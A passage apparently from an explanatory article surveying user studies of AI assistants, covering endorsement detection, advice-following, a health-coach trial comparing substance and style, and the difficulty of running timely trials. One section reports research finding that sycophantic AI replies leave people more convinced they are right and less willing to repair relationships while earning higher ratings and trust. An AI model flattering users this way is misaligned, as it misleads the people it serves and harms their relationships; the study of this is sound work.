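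Ordinary readers mostly liked all three. On a scale from 0 to 4, 94 adults rated the helpfulness of a sample of 90 replies, and the averages were 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. When the researchers asked them specifically about endorsement, their majority vote identified only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also often disagreed with each other about endorsement, so inexperience isn't the only reason people miss it.

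Two LLM judges with a detailed rubric came closer to the trained raters' average than the ordinary readers did. So a developer who wants to know whether a model is endorsing too much would do better to ask an LLM judge that specific question than to ask users which reply they prefer. The study does not show whether endorsement does any harm. The readers were judging replies to other people's problems, and the view being endorsed is sometimes correct, as when a friend who canceled dinner really doesn't care.

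*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic replies left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants nonetheless rated these replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

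This is stronger evidence against approval ratings than raters missing an error would be, because the reply people preferred also made them less willing to apologize. However, the experiments measured intentions rather than actions, and someone who is unwilling to apologize at first may do so later.

People may also follow an assistant's advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted casually with the model. Some good advice, especially about careers, takes longer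 than that to help. But a product team that saw three quarters of its users following an assistant's advice would probably consider the assistant a success.

### Substance and style in coaching

Users don't always prefer the assistant with the most pleasant manner. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 31 people talk to five health coaches, all based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about problems such as poor sleep. The researchers counted a coach's grasp of the user's goal and the relevance of its recommendations as substance, and the tone, length, encouragement and empathy of its replies as style. The table shows how often users ranked each coach first or second.

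| Coach | Overall | Substance, average | Style, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert instructions, timely advice | 61% | 66% | 44% |
| Basic instructions, timely advice | 58% | 52% | 57% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| Basic instructions, mostly questions | 35% | 32% | 39% |
| Expert instructions, mostly questions | 3% | 7% | 14% |

The lowest-ranked coach was instructed to be motivating and to listen actively, as professional coaches had recommended, but it kept asking questions and was slow to offer anything useful. Users found its encouragement irritating. They had to force an end to 71% of their conversations with it, compared with less than 20% for the two coaches that gave timely advice.

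The evidence for the general claim that substance matters more is weaker. Across the five coaches, overall preference correlates at 0.98 with the substance scores and 0.93 with the style scores, and five data points are too few to separate correlations that close. The top two coaches offer a better comparison, because one had a clear lead on substance and the other on style. The coach that led on substance was ranked first overall by 42% of users, and the one that led on style by 26%.

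"Substance" here is also as judged by users, and the trial did not measure whether they slept better. Users were less satisfied with coaches that explored the motivation behind their goals, although professional coaches had recommended doing so. The questions may have been clumsy, or they may have been useful but not enjoyable. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it ended with the conversation.

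### Slow trials and short tasks

A good trial takes months to recruit for, run and analyze, and newer models come out in the meantime. The people in these trials used models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all several generations behind those at the top of Arena's ranking in November 2026. Chi and colleagues were able to use a much newer model partly because they collected single replies to old posts instead of following people through conversations.

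Newer models could change the results in either direction. A better medical assistant might ask for the facts that users leave out, and a more persuasive one might make its mistakes harder to question. Findings about people will probably remain true for longer. For example, programmers with better tools still can't observe how long a task would have taken without them.

The tasks are also few, and researchers tend to pick ones they can finish scoring within an hour or so. A task about an embassy on an imaginary map, for example, has one right answer and no stakes for the user. Even a correct result may not be the outcome that matters. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI help significantly improved people's performance while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage once it was gone. Those who did best with help tended to do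 worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker participants may have relied on the AI more, so this doesn't prove that the help held anyone back. Performance without help may not matter for an employee who will always have the assistant, but it matters for a student with an exam next week, which is a good reason not to judge a tutor by homework done with its help.

METR found that trials comparing AI with no AI are becoming harder to run because fewer people will give up their AI tools. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks so that participants can't withhold any. Comparing two chat models is easier because everyone in the trial can have an assistant. A company can assign the models at random, hide the models' names, and check a week later whether each participant's printer works.
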